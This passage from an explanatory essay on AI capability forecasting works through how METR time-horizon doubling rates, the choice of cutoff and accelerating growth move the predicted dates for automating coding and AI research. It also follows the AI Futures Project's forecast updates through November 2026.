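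The four-month figure is also uncertain because the causes of the recent speed-up may not last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of this speed-up to AI progress having become easier, and gives reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) as an example. If developers exhaust the easy gains from this method, growth could fall back towards the long-run rate. If AI is now doing much of the work of speeding up research, the true figure could be even shorter than four months.

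Even a reasonable compromise between the two rates can quickly become outdated, as a forecast from early 2026 shows. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 hours, a full work-week, as her 80th. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which took more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year.

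### Adding the gap between tests and work

The same formula can convert a gap between test results and real work into time, since the gap is a ratio. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates a 33-fold gap for research at OpenAI, which is about five doublings. That adds 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and 35 months if it is seven. The estimate is for the 80% horizon, so the delay applies to the table's 80% dates. At that success rate, the date for a work-week of real research would move from July 2027 to March 2029 on the faster trend, and from June 2028 to May 2031 on the slower one.

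If the work-week is measured in a newcomer's hours rather than an insider's, the remaining gap is only about two- to sevenfold. That adds 4 to 11 months at the faster pace and 7 to 20 months at the slower one.

These additions assume a constant gap. If the gap is widening, horizons in real work double more slowly, which can delay the date by years. OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon doubled about every three and a half months or about every year and a half, depending on whether the curves for March and October 2026 share a slope. At those rates, it would reach a work-week in August 2028 or in late 2037.

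### What happened when forecasters changed a cutoff

Kwa and colleagues forecast in 2025 that the 50% horizon would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. In his January 2026 note, Kwa still gave 2030 as the result of extending the long-run trend. The table puts the same cutoff in June 2027 or April 2028. The definition of the cutoff is unchanged, and even the later date uses a doubling time close to the one in the original paper, but the starting point is higher. The best models of March 2025 had horizons of about 50 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons would have reached roughly three hours by spring 2026, but they reached 16 hours.

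A change of cutoff played a larger part at the AI Futures Project. The group forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its model used time horizons to estimate how much progress this would take. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

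His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But he also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the group adopted METR's newer task suite and added three recent models. The update doesn't say how much each change contributed. A simple calculation can separate the effect of the new cutoff from that of the shorter doubling time. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about an hour and assumes exponential growth and work-years of 2,000 hours.

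| 80% horizon required | Wait if doubling takes 5.5 months | Wait if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three work-years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One work-year | 60 months | 44 months |

The lower cutoff shortens the wait by 6 to 9 months, and the shorter doubling time shortens it by 16 to 19. By this arithmetic, the cutoff accounts for between a quarter and a third of the combined reduction. All four waits are longer than Kokotajlo's dates imply, because his model allows for faster-than-exponential growth and for AI speeding up research.

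In the same update, Eli Lifland's median forecast moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's. He shortened his estimated doubling time to 4.5 months, and the group lists no change in the horizon he required. New evidence about the rate of progress was therefore enough to move his forecast by a year and a half without a lower cutoff.

Changes to the forecasting model can move the date even more. When AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its expected date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025). Much of that delay came from assuming that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. Under the formula, with a doubling time of 5.5 months, producing a four-year delay by changing only the cutoff would require a cutoff more than 400 times as long.

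By August 2026, the group had lost some confidence in using any horizon cutoff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of one means no speedup, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend to the level expected of an automated coder. For example, if AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, reaching an uplift of nine would take three doublings of uplift minus one, from one to eight.

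This avoids translating task lengths into a company's needs, but someone still has to choose the level of uplift that counts as an automated coder. The method also depends on good measurements of uplift, and estimates of how much AI raises productivity at AI companies vary widely. The new method left the group's dates nearly unchanged, which mildly supports the old ones. However, the same people chose the assumptions both times, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

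### The same milestone under different definitions

A verbal definition can hide a choice of cutoff just as large as the choice between a week and a year. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She had defined full automation of AI R&D as the point where firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls that threshold "pretty arbitrary" and describes three milestones that could replace it:

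- Adequacy is the point where AI systems could make any progress at all with no humans involved. Humans would still add a great deal.
- Parity is the point where removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- Supremacy is the point where removing the humans would speed progress up, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Her 25% threshold lies a little beyond parity. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy at most one more year after that. If a couple means two, the waits are about two, four and five years, so choosing supremacy instead of adequacy as the cutoff makes the wait two and a half times as long.

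These milestones differ in how much human help remains, and none is defined by a task length and success rate, which makes them useful for interpreting a horizon cutoff. A 50% success rate on work-month tasks might be enough for adequacy if systems could check their own work and try again, but far too low for supremacy. Two people could therefore agree on every row of the table above and still give dates years apart for the automation of AI research, because they have different milestones in mind.

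Cotra's sequence also shows why the early milestones are hard to use as alarms. She points out that a company would have no reason to hand its research over to AI systems that could only just do it alone, so nobody would easily notice that they had reached adequacy.

### If the doublings get shorter

Exponential growth keeps every doubling the same length. If each one instead takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, the wait for n doublings is

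wait = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

where T is the length of the first doubling. With r = 0.9, a four-month doubling is followed by one of 3.6 months, then one of 3.2. Because the terms shrink, even infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − r), which is 40 months in this case.

The next table gives waits in months from April 2026. These are also arithmetic, calculated from the formula with the same starting horizons and a first doubling of four months. One column is for growth that slows down (r = 1.1).

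| Cutoff | Each doubling 10% longer | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week at 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Work-month at 50% | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Work-year at 50% | 38 | 28 | 21 | 16 |
| Work-year at 80% | 57 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| Work-year at 99% | 99 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| Unlimited length | never | never | 40 | 20 |

If task length grows faster than exponentially, the estimated dates for different cutoffs move closer together, especially for the longest tasks. When every doubling takes the same time, a work-week at 50% success and a work-year at 99% are nearly four years apart. The gap falls to about two years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and to 14 months if each is 20% shorter. Kokotajlo's cut from three work-years to one, at 80% success, would bring the date forward by 6 months with equal doublings, but by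 only about three weeks if each doubling is 20% shorter. If growth slows instead, the gaps widen, to almost eight years between the same work-week and work-year cutoffs.

Assumptions about acceleration barely change the date for a near cutoff, such as a work-week at 50% success, because it is only a little over one doubling away. They matter much more for a work-year, where a small change in r moves the date by years. Kwa's note makes this point about the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there is little data to determine the parameter's value.

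There are two reasons to expect shorter doublings, and people sometimes conflate them. One concerns the tasks. A system with general intelligence would arguably have no limit on task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth would have to become faster than exponential. Kwa considers this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the change would begin. It could start at a horizon of two days, if longer tasks need few new skills, or at a horizon of ten years. In the AI Futures Project's model, this question is about effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and Lifland and his co-authors say that disagreement over it can lead to vastly different predictions.

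The other reason is that AI systems could speed up research by helping to build their successors. Every doubling could then arrive sooner, even if each longer task were just as hard as the exponential trend suggests. Davidson asks whether this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. For that to happen, more capable models have to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable models. If any of these steps were too weak, progress would stop accelerating.

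Davidson thinks recent evidence considerably strengthens the link from better models to more labour. On the link from labour to total effort, he argues that the pace of progress nearly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. This argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could become a problem later. He changed his view only a little on the last link, from effort to better models, and concludes that the question "could go either way".

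Davidson expects fully automated AI R&D to make progress two to three times faster, even without any further acceleration. That would shorten the later intervals in the table. Suppose automation arrived when the 50% horizon was a work-month. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would normally take another 14 months to reach a work-year, but only five to seven at two to three times the pace.

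### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, new evidence moved forecasts further than any plausible change of cutoff at the 80% level had. Five days after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defines this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

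This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, since the system has to replace researchers as well as programmers. Yet its new date is earlier than the mid-2028 that Kokotajlo gave for the automated coder in spring, because the group now expects faster progress. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That leaves at most a year or so between replacing AI researchers and replacing office workers in general, a short gap of the kind that accelerating growth would produce.

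METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters calculated from METR's figures that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In spring, the group had said events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

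Mowshowitz thinks the update was in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He adds that small differences in acceleration can change the timing dramatically, as the steep changes in the lower rows of the last table show. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

The evidence behind the change is hard for outsiders to weigh. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complaining that METR's report, after Anthropic's cuts, "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. METR's own range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, also leaves the dates very uncertain. A four-month doubling time would shorten to about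 three months at a factor of 1.3 and 40 days at a factor of 3. From the same starting point, work-month tasks at 80% success would then be either a year and a half away or less than eight months away.
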